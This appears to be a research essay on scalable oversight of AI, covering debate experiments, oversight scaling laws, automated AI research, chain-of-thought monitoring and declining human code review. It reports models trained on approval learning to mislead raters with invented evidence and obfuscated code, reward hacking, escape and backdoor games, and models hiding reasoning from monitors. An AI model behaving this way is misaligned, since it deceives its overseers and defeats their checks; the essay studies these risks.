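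Recchia and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues that fits these results. Across 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. Together they usually did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better, as is the case when people oversee more capable systems.

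### Debates about a story the judge can't read

Debate, in which two sides argue for opposite answers, has done better. For *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited 19 people, most from New York University's debate team. Two debaters read a science-fiction story and argued about what happened in it. The judge hadn't read the story and saw only their arguments and short quotations, which the software marked as genuine.

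The researchers compared debate with consultancy, where the judge questions a single adviser who has to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. Debates were also shorter and revealed only 3.5% of the story on average.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues ran a larger version in which AI models did the arguing.

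| Who argued, and who judged | Judge alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People argued, people judged (Michael and colleagues) | about 50% | 74% | 84% |
| AI argued, people judged (Michael and colleagues) | about 50% | 80% | 78% |
| AI argued, people judged (Khan and colleagues) | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI argued, AI judged (Khan and colleagues) | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The AI debaters of 2023 didn't help judges, because GPT-4 argued badly. It repeated quotations and often failed to answer its opponent. As a consultant, it was also bad at misleading judges, who were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and only 74% when it argued for the right one. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer misled the judge 40% of the time.

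Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the models were, by having them write several arguments and keep the one that another model rated most convincing. AI judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. This is the best evidence so far for the central claim of debate, that an opponent makes lying harder than telling the truth. Debaters had an advantage when arguing for the correct answer, and it grew with their skill.

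The judges' mistakes also suggest that consultancy would become less reliable with more skilled participants, while debate might become more reliable. In 52% of the human consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant, which would be harder with a cleverer one. In 46% of the debates they got wrong, the honest debater had overlooked useful evidence, which a better debater might have found. Michael and colleagues note that dishonest debaters would improve too, and that nobody knows whether the ones in their experiment had found the best ways to deceive.

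### Debates where the judge can see everything

When debaters argue about a story the judge can't read, the judge gets information from them as well as arguments. To separate the two, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested AI judges on nine kinds of question. Three involved an article that only the debaters could read. For the others, which included mathematics, logic and graduate-level science, the judge had the same information as the debaters, so the debaters' only advantage was ability.

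Kenton and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy on every kind of question. But a consultant who is wrong half the time is easy to beat, and they also had the judges answer without help. When there was no hidden article, debate gave judges weaker than the debaters little or no advantage over answering alone, and the weakest judge did better alone. When there was a hidden article, judges did best by reading it themselves.

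Kenton and colleagues also looked at cases where the stronger model argued for its own answer, which is closer to how people use AI. When the stronger model argued alone, the judge accepted its answer about equally often whether the answer was right or wrong. When another model argued against it, the judge rejected far more of its wrong answers, but also a few more of its right ones.

That trade can be worth making even if it lowers the judge's overall accuracy. Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly. With a lone adviser, the judge accepts 90% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones, so 83% of the verdicts are correct. With a debate, the judge accepts 85% of the right answers and 55% of the wrong ones, so 81% are correct. The judge now rejects 25 more wrong answers, but also 45 more right ones. A county approving bridges might want that trade, though a company choosing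 restaurant recommendations wouldn't.

The newest test with human judges used a much stronger model. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people and had Claude Opus 4.5 argue about little-known developments in science and technology. About half of the participants started with a false belief about the subject, for example that supersonic airliners had never existed. Both before and after reading a short debate, participants chose between two more specific claims, such as that a crash in 2000 involved a commercial flight or that it involved a test flight.

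Reading a debate raised judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain. People who questioned a single adviser showed no real change, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group, however, had started below the 50% expected from guessing. With roughly 90 judges, the margin of error on its final score is about ten points, so 57.6% isn't clearly better than guessing. Another group's accuracy rose from 52% to 63% after reading debates, but that gain wasn't significant once the researchers corrected for the number of tests they had run.

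Combining several people's verdicts helped more. When Carro and colleagues grouped the judges and weighted their votes by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the question after the debate did not improve accuracy.

Confidence was a weaker guide to accuracy in the 2026 experiment than in the hidden-story experiments. Khan and colleagues found that human judges were at least 75% confident in about two-thirds of their verdicts, and 94% of those verdicts were right. In the 2026 experiment, only 75% were right among the most confident 28% of verdicts.

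Among AI judges in the same study, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90% after reading debates. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though this could be chance, and Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. The earlier *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that AI judges imitating people with particular backgrounds and beliefs about COVID-19 reached 78.5% accuracy with debate, compared with 70.1% for human judges. Whether an AI model can stand in for a human judge therefore seems to depend on the model and the subject, so a developer would have to test each combination.

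### What happens when a model trains on approval

In most of these experiments, the models had never trained against the judge. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested what happens when they do. They trained two small language models, one on questions about long passages and one on programming problems, to earn high ratings from an automatic stand-in for human raters. People then judged the models' work from before and after this training, without knowing which was which. They had three minutes for each question, with the passage in front of them, or ten minutes for each program, which they could run.

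The training barely improved the models' accuracy, but people approved of their work more often. On the reading questions, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65% with one rating system and from 47% to 70% with another. For wrong programs it rose from 30% to 48%.

Suppose half of a model's answers are wrong and people accept 80% of the right ones. If they also accept 41% of the wrong ones, an accepted answer has a 66% chance of being right. If they accept 65% of the wrong ones, the chance is 55%, barely above the 50% for an answer picked at random.

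Nobody had asked the models to mislead anyone. The reading model learned to invent authoritative-sounding evidence and to defend wrong answers without contradicting itself. The programming model learned to write tangled code that passed simple tests. People who can't follow a program have to rely on tests, and the people checking the code typically wrote only two or three easy ones. They spent slightly longer on the programs written after the training but still made more mistakes in judging them.

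Wen and colleagues also trained models using the correct answers as the reward. These misled people much less than the models trained on ratings, so the problem came from the ratings rather than from training itself. A detector that almost perfectly identified code from a model with a deliberately planted flaw did little better than chance on the models trained on ratings.

The experiment was limited because the models were small and people had only three minutes. But they had the whole passage or a working program in front of them, so they were misled about work they were able to check.

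Training can also make a model's work easier to check. In a 2024 experiment cited by Zhang and colleagues, Kirchner and colleagues trained a model to write solutions that a weaker model could verify. People with limited time also found these solutions easier to check.

Debate might also give a model better training signals than a lone rater would. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tests this use of debate. Carro and colleagues cite two other 2026 experiments in which researchers trained models through debate. One found that debate reduced reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing what people wanted. In the other, the models got better at mathematics but also learned to exploit the weaker model judging them.

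### How success falls as the gap grows

A method that works when the judge is slightly weaker than the model may fail when the judge is much weaker. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured this with games between an overseer and a system that tries to get past it. They gave each AI model a rating for each role using the Elo system from chess, in which the overseer's chance of winning is

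1 / (1 + 10^((*S* − *O*)/400)),

where *O* is the overseer's rating at the game and *S* is the system's. If the ratings are equal, the chance is 50%. If the system is 400 points ahead, it is 9%.

They played four games. In Mafia, villagers try to identify a killer among them. In Debate, a judge has to pick the correct side. In Backdoor Code, the system hides a malicious function in a program and the overseer looks for it. In Wargames, an AI system tries to escape from a fictional company while a monitor tries to stop it and another model narrates.

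Engels and colleagues then asked how well a chain of overseers would work, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. The chain works only if every check succeeds. Adding steps narrows the capability gap at each check but also adds checks that can fail, so after a certain point more steps make the chain less likely to succeed. Suppose that when an overseer and a system have equal general ability, the overseer is rated 400 points higher at the game, and that each point of general ability adds one point to either side's rating. If the final system is 400 points more capable than the first overseer, a single check succeeds 50% of the time, two steps of 200 points succeed 58% of the time, and four steps of 100 succeed 52% of the time.

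When they applied this model to their measurements, with a 400-point difference in general ability, they estimated the following chances of success:

| Game | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The overseers' chances fell further when the systems were stronger. Debate looks best partly because a judge who guesses between two sides is right half the time, but the games also differed in who benefited from extra ability. In the main debate test, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no harder to judge. In Backdoor Code, extra ability helped attackers more than overseers. The attackers got better at writing malicious functions that worked, but not at hiding them.

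These percentages are too uncertain to use as forecasts. The escape attempts were role-play, the hidden functions were often obvious to people, and the debaters had no chance to collude. Still, oversight would have to improve a great deal to meet the standards of other dangerous industries. Engels and colleagues note that US regulators expect a nuclear reactor's core to be damaged less than once in 10,000 years of operation. An overseer would need a rating about 1,600 points above the system it was watching to fail only once in 10,000 games.

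### Research judged by a score

In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which AI agents running on Claude researched oversight by looking for better ways for a weak model to train a stronger one. Anthropic scored the agents by how much they recovered of the performance gap between the weak model and a perfectly taught strong one. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week, and the agents recovered 97%.

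If the weak model scored 60% and the strong model could reach 80%, the researchers' method would bring the strong model to 64.6% and the agents' method to 79.4%. The agents worked for 800 hours in total, perhaps ten times as long as the two people, and used about $18,000 of computing. They shared their findings with each other and designed every experiment themselves.

But the result didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. With the score, they could tell without following every experiment that the agents' methods worked on the test problem, but they had to try the methods elsewhere to find out whether they worked in general.

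An agent that tries hundreds of ideas and keeps the ones that score highest on a test will tend to keep some that work only on that test. Researchers can guard against this by holding back a second set of problems that the agent never sees. This works if the second set resembles the problems people eventually care about, but here those problems have no known answers to score against.

The experiment is good evidence that agents can search for methods when people supply a trustworthy score. It is much weaker evidence that people could judge the same agents' work on a problem that has no trustworthy score, such as deciding which dangers to study first.

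### AI models as reviewers

If people can't judge the work, they might have other AI systems judge it. Anthropic estimates that its automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents, but that estimate doesn't include false alarms. Suppose a company makes 10,000 code changes, nine of which would cause an incident. A reviewer that catches three of the nine but wrongly flags 2% of the sound changes will give engineers about 200 false warnings, and they may start to ignore its warnings.

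AI judges can also be biased toward their own work. Zhang and colleagues cite research which found that AI judges favor answers because of their length or position, or because the judge wrote them. Kenton and colleagues suspected a similar bias when judges from Google's Gemini family rated an OpenAI model lower than they had expected.

To measure its models' progress, Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had sent a project in an unhelpful direction, and asked various Claude models what they would have done. Another Claude model, which could see how the project had turned out, judged whether the person or the model had the better idea. In these cases, which Anthropic had picked because the person's choice could have been better, the judge preferred its best model's idea 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. A constant bias toward Claude's ideas would inflate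 both figures but wouldn't explain the increase. People could measure the bias by judging a sample of the same pairs without knowing who had suggested what.

Using more reviewers helps only if they differ. Carro and colleagues set up panels of AI judges and told some of them to hold a true belief about the subject and others a false one. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges tended to give in to the majority whether or not it was right. A lone dissenter abandoned a right answer 26% of the time but corrected a wrong one only 18% of the time. When the copies had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. Panels of seven judges drawn from different models improved from 58% to 64% through discussion. Adding more copies of the same model made no significant difference.

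### Work beyond every expert

The encouraging results on debate rely on software that confirmed every quotation in the hidden-story quizzes was genuine, and frontier research may lack such a check. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without it, a dishonest debater could have made up a different story, and the judge would have had no way to tell. The stories were also short, and somebody had already read each one and written down the answer. An AI system's knowledge of how a new alloy behaves might come from patterns across thousands of experiments, with no passage that anyone could quote.

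In some research, a judge can check evidence much as they could check a quotation from a story. A debater can point to a line of code and the judge can run it, or cite a measurement and the judge can repeat it. Debates about such work might go almost as well as debates about stories. Long-term plans and arguments about future AI systems offer fewer facts a judge can check, so debates about them are probably most like the tests with nothing hidden from the judge, where debate helped only modestly.

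The experiments may also make dishonesty look easier to catch than it will be. Nearly all the AI debaters and advisers came from companies that had trained them to be honest, and they lied only because researchers assigned them a wrong answer to defend. GPT-4's lies in 2023 were clumsy enough to detect. Nobody knows how well judges would do against a capable system that had its own reasons to deceive them.

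The discouraging results seem more likely to carry over to harder work. People accepted wrong answers from models trained for approval even with the passage in front of them, and they would be less likely to notice errors in harder work. Expert reviewers with weeks would do better than raters with three minutes, but the next round of training could then reward errors the experts missed.

Even a well-run debate can't correct an error in a source that both sides trust. If a county bases its flood plan on a faulty soil survey, two debaters could quote the survey accurately, and the judge could confirm every quotation and still approve the plan's levees.

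## How fast AI research is outgrowing human review

Better ways of judging AI work will help only if people have time to use them. That time depends on how quickly the work is growing and whether the growth speeds itself up, as Good expected. AI companies now publish figures on how much of their research is done by AI, and Bodkin and colleagues have measured how closely people review code at more than 200 organizations.

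### A simple model of an explosion

Let *S* be the ability of AI software, meaning how much research it can do in a month on a given set of computers. Let *E* be all the research effort that has gone into improving it so far. Suppose that

*S* = *E*ʳ,

where *r* measures how well research pays off. If *r* is 1, doubling the total effort doubles ability. If *r* is 1.5, raising the total by 59% is enough.

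Suppose also that AI does all the research, so effort accumulates at a rate proportional to *S*. Each doubling of ability takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much new effort as the one before, because the easiest ideas are gone. But research also goes twice as fast after each doubling, so the next one takes 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/*r* − 1), times as long as the last. For an *r* of 1.5, that is 1.59 ÷ 2, or 0.79.

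If the first doubling takes 12 months, the model gives these results:

| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Eleventh doubling | First ten doublings together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 68 months | 25 years |
| 1 | 1 | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.5 | 0.79 | 1.2 months | 4.4 years |
| 2 | 0.71 | 11 days | 3.3 years |

Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. The formula predicts infinite ability in just under five years for an *r* of 1.5. That is impossible, so something would have to slow the process before then.

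Human review would fall behind much sooner. With *r* at 1.5, AI does about 100 times as much research during the eleventh doubling as during the first, in a tenth of the time. If a team could review everything at the start and its capacity stayed the same, by then it could review about 0.1% of the work in the same depth. AI capability would double three more times during a three-month trial of comprehension audits, so the auditors would be reporting on research from systems an eighth as capable as those in use when the trial ended.

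Review falls behind even without an explosion. When *r* is 1, the share that the team can review also drops to 0.1% after ten doublings, but this takes ten years instead of about four and a half. People could use the extra time to train a generation of reviewers, for example, or to find out which automatic checks work.

Limits on computing power could turn this explosion into a gradual slowdown. AI researchers need computers to run experiments, so doubling research labor might not double the rate of progress. Suppose it raises the rate by only 41% when the number of computers is fixed. With *r* still at 1.5, each doubling now takes 1.59 ÷ 1.41, or 1.12, times as long as the last, and the eleventh takes about 38 months. Building more data centers would speed up progress again, but only as fast as people could build them.

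*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimated in March 2025 that the computing power available for running AI was growing about 2.5-fold a year and that AI models were becoming about 10 times more efficient each year. If those trends continued until AI was doing as much research as people, AI research effort would then grow at least 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows less than 5%. Reviewers who could check all of the AI's work at the start of a year could check only about 4% of it by the end. The paper expects training runs to grow roughly another 10,000-fold before they hit limits on electricity and other resources, probably within a decade.

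### Thorstad's case against an explosion

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad challenges the idea that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He grants that AI may reach human level, but argues that nobody has given good enough reasons to expect rapid growth to continue so far beyond it.

One of Thorstad's arguments is that good ideas get harder to find once the easy ones are gone. In the 1950s, drug companies got more than forty new drugs approved in the United States for every billion dollars they spent on research, adjusted for inflation, but by the 2000s they got less than one.

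The growth model already accounts for research problems getting harder, since each doubling takes more effort than the last. Thorstad acknowledges that many arguments for an explosion do the same. The dispute is therefore about whether AI adds research effort faster than the problems get harder, which in the model means whether *r* is above 1.

Computer chips, another of Thorstad's examples, may point the other way. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold, so it took about eighteen times as much research to keep the number of transistors on a chip doubling every two years. Over that period, the number doubled about twenty times. If total research effort also rose about eighteenfold, *r* for transistor counts would be nearly 5. Thorstad has a good reply: more transistors don't make a computer proportionately more intelligent. The number of transistors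 on a chip grew about 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times smarter.

Bottlenecks are a more serious problem for the explosion. If nine-tenths of a process can be sped up without limit and the rest can't be sped up at all, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. Thorstad points out that better hardware requires mines, factories and power plants, and that a delay in any one of them could hold up the rest.

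Thorstad also warns against extending a curve from its steepest part. A 1960 model projected that world population would become infinite in 2026. Growth slowed instead, and in 2019 the United Nations expected population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

These are good reasons to distrust a forecast of ten or twenty doublings, but they matter less for the next few. Thorstad accepts that diminishing returns may not severely threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. Even three doublings would give reviewers eight times as much to read.

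### What the companies report

Claude's share of the code merged into Anthropic's shared codebase rose from the low single digits before February 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026. According to Anthropic, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

Anthropic warns that the increase in lines of code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and barely reflects quality. In March, the company asked 130 research employees to compare their output using its Mythos Preview model with what they would have produced without AI. The median estimate was about four times as much, though the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

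Lines of code measure reviewers' workload better than they measure progress, because reviewers have to read the useless lines too. If each engineer merges eight times as much code and colleagues still review all of it, an engineer who used to spend an hour a day on reviews would need eight hours to do them as carefully. Anthropic says human code review has become a new bottleneck.

Human review therefore limits how fast AI can improve itself. If review takes a tenth of a project's time and AI makes everything else instantaneous, the project will be ten times faster, and all the remaining time will be spent on review. To go faster still, the company has to make review quicker or do less of it. A company that insisted on thorough human review would slow an intelligence explosion, but it would also have a strong motive to relax that requirement.

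Bodkin and colleagues report that, by Anthropic's own measure, Claude "led" 26% of the company's research and development work in August. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a general request, while a person supervised, corrected its course and approved the result. The definition doesn't require that person to understand the result.

In about June 2026, the agents in OpenAI's research organization began running for more total hours than its staff worked. By mid-August, the agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every human workday. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes this as more than three days of research output, but OpenAI measured running time rather than output, so an agent that spends eight hours on a failed experiment still adds a full day to the total.

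In mid-August, OpenAI's median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and one in ten used more than $7,000. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) puts the top researchers' use at up to $23,000 a day.

OpenAI also estimates how often agents finish the tasks that researchers give them without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures:

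| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. Monitoring is a form of checking, so researchers are handing some of the checking to agents along with the work.

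These figures don't show how fast research as a whole is advancing. Researchers choose which tasks to delegate, and may give agents harder ones as the agents improve. In September, OpenAI wrote that the overall pace of research probably wouldn't rise as fast as such measures, because the tasks hardest to automate, and eventually computing power, would hold it back. Its researchers were each running more experiments than ever, but they also had far more computers than in 2025.

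A higher success rate can make review weaker. In the six months before September, people had to step in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks in the 4–8 hour range. Each time, somebody had a reason to look at what the agent was doing. As agents need less help, people will have fewer chances to notice flaws that don't stop the work.

### Whether the growth is feeding on itself

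An explosion requires each generation of AI to speed up work on the next. The best sign of this is that progress seems to have accelerated. Anthropic cites METR's measurements of the longest software tasks that AI models can complete in about half of attempts, where a task's length is how long it takes a person. That length used to double every seven months and now doubles roughly every four. In the growth model, doublings get shorter when *r* is above 1. But more spending on computers or a new training method could also have shortened the doubling time once, without shortening it further.

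AI progress is also getting harder to measure. METR could say only that Mythos Preview managed tasks of at least 16 hours, because METR was running out of harder tasks to test it on. In November, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure as they improved. People who wanted to use such measurements to trigger a slowdown would therefore have to rely on them when they were least precise.

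AI is very good at improving something when people have defined the goal. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up the code that trains a small AI system. In May 2025 its best model made the code about 3 times faster, and by April 2026 another model made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the same code 4 times faster.

Choosing the goal has proved harder for AI. Anthropic reports that Claude is still well behind skilled people at this, and that people are still better at deciding which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. At OpenAI, high-level planning still made up very little of what agents produced in August.

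On smaller decisions, how well Claude compares with a researcher depends on how good the researcher's own choice was. When Anthropic picked moments where a researcher had taken a wrong turn, the judge preferred the best model's idea 64% of the time. In 127 other moments, where the researcher's next step was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

In the growth model, AI does all of the research, but in mid-2026 it was not yet doing so. Anthropic replies to this kind of objection that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. On that view, AI could speed up research a great deal even if people kept choosing the direction. Research would still depend on people, though, and their time would limit its pace.

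Poor research also has to be reviewed. If agents overstated their results, their reports would mislead anyone who read nothing else. A company whose agents produced a thousand such reports would need a lot of expert time to find the few good ones. Human review could therefore fall behind well before AI could build its own successor.

### Reading what models think

If people can't read all the work an AI system produces, they could check how the system did it. Many AI models write out their reasoning as they work, and researchers call this written reasoning a chain of thought. OpenAI has relied on these chains of thought to catch misbehavior, since a model that plans to cheat on a test often writes down the plan.

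In September, Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, warned that "our ability to rely on CoT [chain-of-thought] monitoring is progressively diminishing." As Kahn explains, advanced models such as GPT-6 Astra can manipulate the reasoning they write down. They can also complete some complicated tasks without writing any. Pachocki expects progress in AI to depend increasingly on how confident people are in their monitoring.

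*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, November 2026) examined what affects models' ability to reason without writing anything down and their ability to control what they write. Models that were better at predicting text before any further training were also better at unwritten reasoning, and some design changes improved it too. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could give models more control over what they wrote. The researchers call both abilities imperfect measures of how hard a model is to monitor, but conclude that monitoring will get harder as models become more intelligent.

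If they are right, the written record will become less informative just as people need it more. An agent's log might show a sensible plan and a clean result but omit the reasoning that mattered. Researchers can still watch what a model does or study its internal workings, but those methods would have to make up for what the log leaves out.

### What has happened to code review

Much of the best public evidence on human review comes from open-source software, where anyone can see who commented on a change. Bodkin and colleagues studied 2,135 projects at 224 organizations that develop AI. They compared the first three months of 2024, before coding agents were common, with the period from October 2025 to June 2026. By the end, at least 17% of proposed changes showed traces of AI use, and the true share was probably higher because many tools leave no trace. The median regular contributor submitted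 nearly three times as much code as in early 2024.

| Changes that went into the software | Early 2024 | June 2026, AI-assisted | June 2026, other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share that another person reviewed | 77% | 71% | 79% |
| Human comments per thousand lines | 4.0 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Average length of a reviewed change | 366 lines | 772 lines | 603 lines |
| Human comments per reviewed change | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

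The first row shows that people still reviewed the code, but comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of the early-2024 rate for AI-assisted changes and 46% for the others. The last two rows, calculated from the researchers' monthly totals, help explain the fall. Reviewers left slightly fewer comments on each change, and the changes had become much longer.

Reviewers wrote about twice as many comments in June 2026 as in an average month of early 2024, but on nearly five times as many lines. Some of this growth came from new projects, but comments per line fell by a similar amount in projects that were active throughout.

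People reviewed even less of the code from accounts that submitted at least 300 changes in a single quarter. The share they reviewed fell from about half to 20%, though in projects that were active throughout, it was still 44% in June 2026.

A comment count is a crude measure of attention. A reviewer may read every line and have nothing to say, especially if the code is good or an automatic reviewer has already caught the obvious mistakes. Long changes may include automatically generated files that nobody needs to read. Bodkin and colleagues say only that the figures suggest reduced attention. Companies may also review their private code differently.

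Another way to judge review is to measure the share of changes that a firm later reverses. If a firm's developers doubled their output with AI and that share didn't rise, the result would seem more encouraging than the comment counts.

The two measures don't have to conflict, because one counts review comments and the other counts how often people later reverse a change to the code. If AI writes better code than it used to, reviewers could comment less without the firm having more mistakes to undo. Many of the earlier comments may also have been about style, which rarely makes anyone reverse a change.

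But a firm reverses only the mistakes it notices. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 changes have flaws that show up within weeks, and 5 have flaws that stay hidden for years. If careless review raised the number with hidden flaws to 10, the firm would still reverse 2% of its changes for now. And when output doubles, a steady rate still means more mistakes in total. A firm that used to reverse 20 changes a month would now reverse 40, and its customers might notice.

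A steady rate of reversals would therefore be good evidence that the firm had doubled its output without an obvious loss of quality. It would be weaker evidence that people could catch a rare, well-hidden flaw or explain the code if it failed.

### Whether volume defeats reviewers before difficulty does

Bodkin and colleagues expect reviewers to run out of time long before AI produces work that experts can't understand. The evidence supports them for ordinary code. A review backlog formed at Anthropic without superhuman AI. The number of changes that programmers and their agents save on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, rose from about a billion in all of 2025, or roughly 19 million a week, to 275 million a week by mid-2026. An expert with enough time could probably follow most of these changes.

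Thorstad cites research in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains at chess, Go and weather prediction. With a thousand times as much computing power, a company could run a thousand copies of the same model and get roughly a thousand times as much work. If it used the extra power to make one model smarter, the gain might be much smaller. The amount of work could therefore grow much faster than its difficulty.

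The claim that there is too much output to review is weaker for monitoring. Pachocki worries that a model can leave its real reasoning out of the record, and more reviewers wouldn't recover it. Volume also doesn't explain why people approved wrong answers from the models that Wen and colleagues had trained on ratings, since the reviewers judged one short task at a time. But they had only a few minutes for each task and might have caught more mistakes with more time.

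Simple changes can also be hard to review when there are many of them. Ten thousand changes to a program form almost 50 million pairs, and any pair might interact badly. A reviewer who could judge each change separately might have no idea what they do together. Similarly, a small program could check every step of the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but nobody could follow the argument.

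A company could run short of both review time and relevant experts. If its agents produced two results a month on questions experts had already studied, those experts could judge them. If the agents produced 2,000, the right experts might still exist but wouldn't have time to read them all. If the agents also chose questions nobody had worked on before, there might be no experts to ask.

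## Whether people admit that they do not understand

When nobody has the time or expertise to judge an AI system's work, the person responsible for it can say so, and a company or regulator can then decide what to do. The incentive argument predicts that many people will bluff instead. This is hard to test, because a county engineer who approves a bridge design and later can't explain it may have bluffed, but may also have sincerely but wrongly believed they understood it, or never looked at it properly.

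Ratings could separate illusion from pretence. Suppose the engineer rates their own understanding of the design as 6 out of 7 in front of the county board, 5 in an anonymous survey, and 2 after trying to write out how the bridge works. The one-point difference between the public and anonymous ratings is pretence, and the three-point drop after the writing attempt is illusion, which is the subject of most of the relevant psychology.

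### Sincere overestimates

In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate, on a seven-point scale, how well they understood 48 things, such as zippers and can openers. As *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes, the participants then explained how four of them worked, showing how each step led to the next. They also answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated their understanding again, lower than before.

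People overrated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of capital cities, movie plots or how to cook pasta. People notice at once when they don't know a capital city, but after years of using zippers they can easily mistake familiarity for knowing how zippers work. A programmer who has watched AI-written code run a hundred times may make the same mistake.

Some participants may have knowingly overstated their understanding in their first ratings, then lowered their ratings once they had to write an explanation. But they had little to gain by claiming to understand a zipper, so most of the drop probably came from participants who had sincerely overestimated their understanding.

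People also claim to know things that don't exist. In *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds*, Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2015) asked people about financial concepts, some of them invented. People who thought they knew a lot about finance were more likely to claim knowledge of the invented concepts, regardless of how much they really knew. Warning participants that some concepts were invented didn't weaken this link, which suggests that they weren't just trying to look good. In another of the experiments, summarized in MindBlog's *Overclaiming* (2015), an easy geography quiz made people feel more expert than a hard one did, and they then claimed to be familiar with places that don't exist.

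In *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?*, Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2024) found that true experts claim knowledge they don't have less often, while people who consider themselves experts do so more often. Experts could also stay confident after losing their skill. An engineer with twenty years of experience who has stopped reading code may still feel like an expert long after losing track of how the company's software works.

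People can also be impressed by what they can't follow. In *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) asked 200 people with postgraduate degrees to rate the quality of two research abstracts from 0 to 100. One abstract, chosen at random, ended with an extra sentence containing an equation from an unrelated paper, which made no sense there.

| Field of degree | People | Average advantage of the abstract with the equation |
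|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 points |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 points |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 points |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 points |
| Everyone | 200 | 4.7 points |

The effect was small compared with the differences between individuals, and only the last three rows are statistically significant. People who had read more than a hundred research reports were at least as susceptible as those who had read between ten and a hundred. Technical training may have helped, although Eriksson notes that people with technical degrees could differ from the rest in some other way. The participants were paid 50 cents to fill in an online form and had little reason to pretend, so they were probably sincere. A manager with no training in machine learning might be just as sincerely impressed by an AI system's technical report.

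AI could make such illusions worse. The essay *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may feel they know whatever they could easily get from a search engine or AI, and may mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one. It cites the anthropologist Lisa Messeri, who warned in 2024, with the psychologist M. J. Crockett, that scientists using AI could produce more while understanding less. The older experiments make these concerns plausible, but when researchers have tested programmers who work with AI, many of the programmers seem to know what they have missed.

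### Programmers who know what they have missed

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks that required Trio, a programming library none of them had used before. Half could use an AI assistant that was able to write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI. The programmers with the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to Anthropic's summary of the study, and the gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The assistant saved about two minutes on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

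The way people used the assistant seemed to matter a lot. Four people who let it do all the work finished in 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39%. Two others had it write the code and then asked it questions about it. They took 24 minutes and scored 86%. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own methods, so the two who asked questions may simply have been more diligent.

People who used the assistant also reported learning less than the other group did. In their comments, some said they had been lazy or still had gaps in their understanding. They didn't seem to have an illusion of understanding, but they filled in the survey after the quiz, which may have shown them what they didn't know, much as having to explain a zipper did for Rozenblit and Keil's participants.

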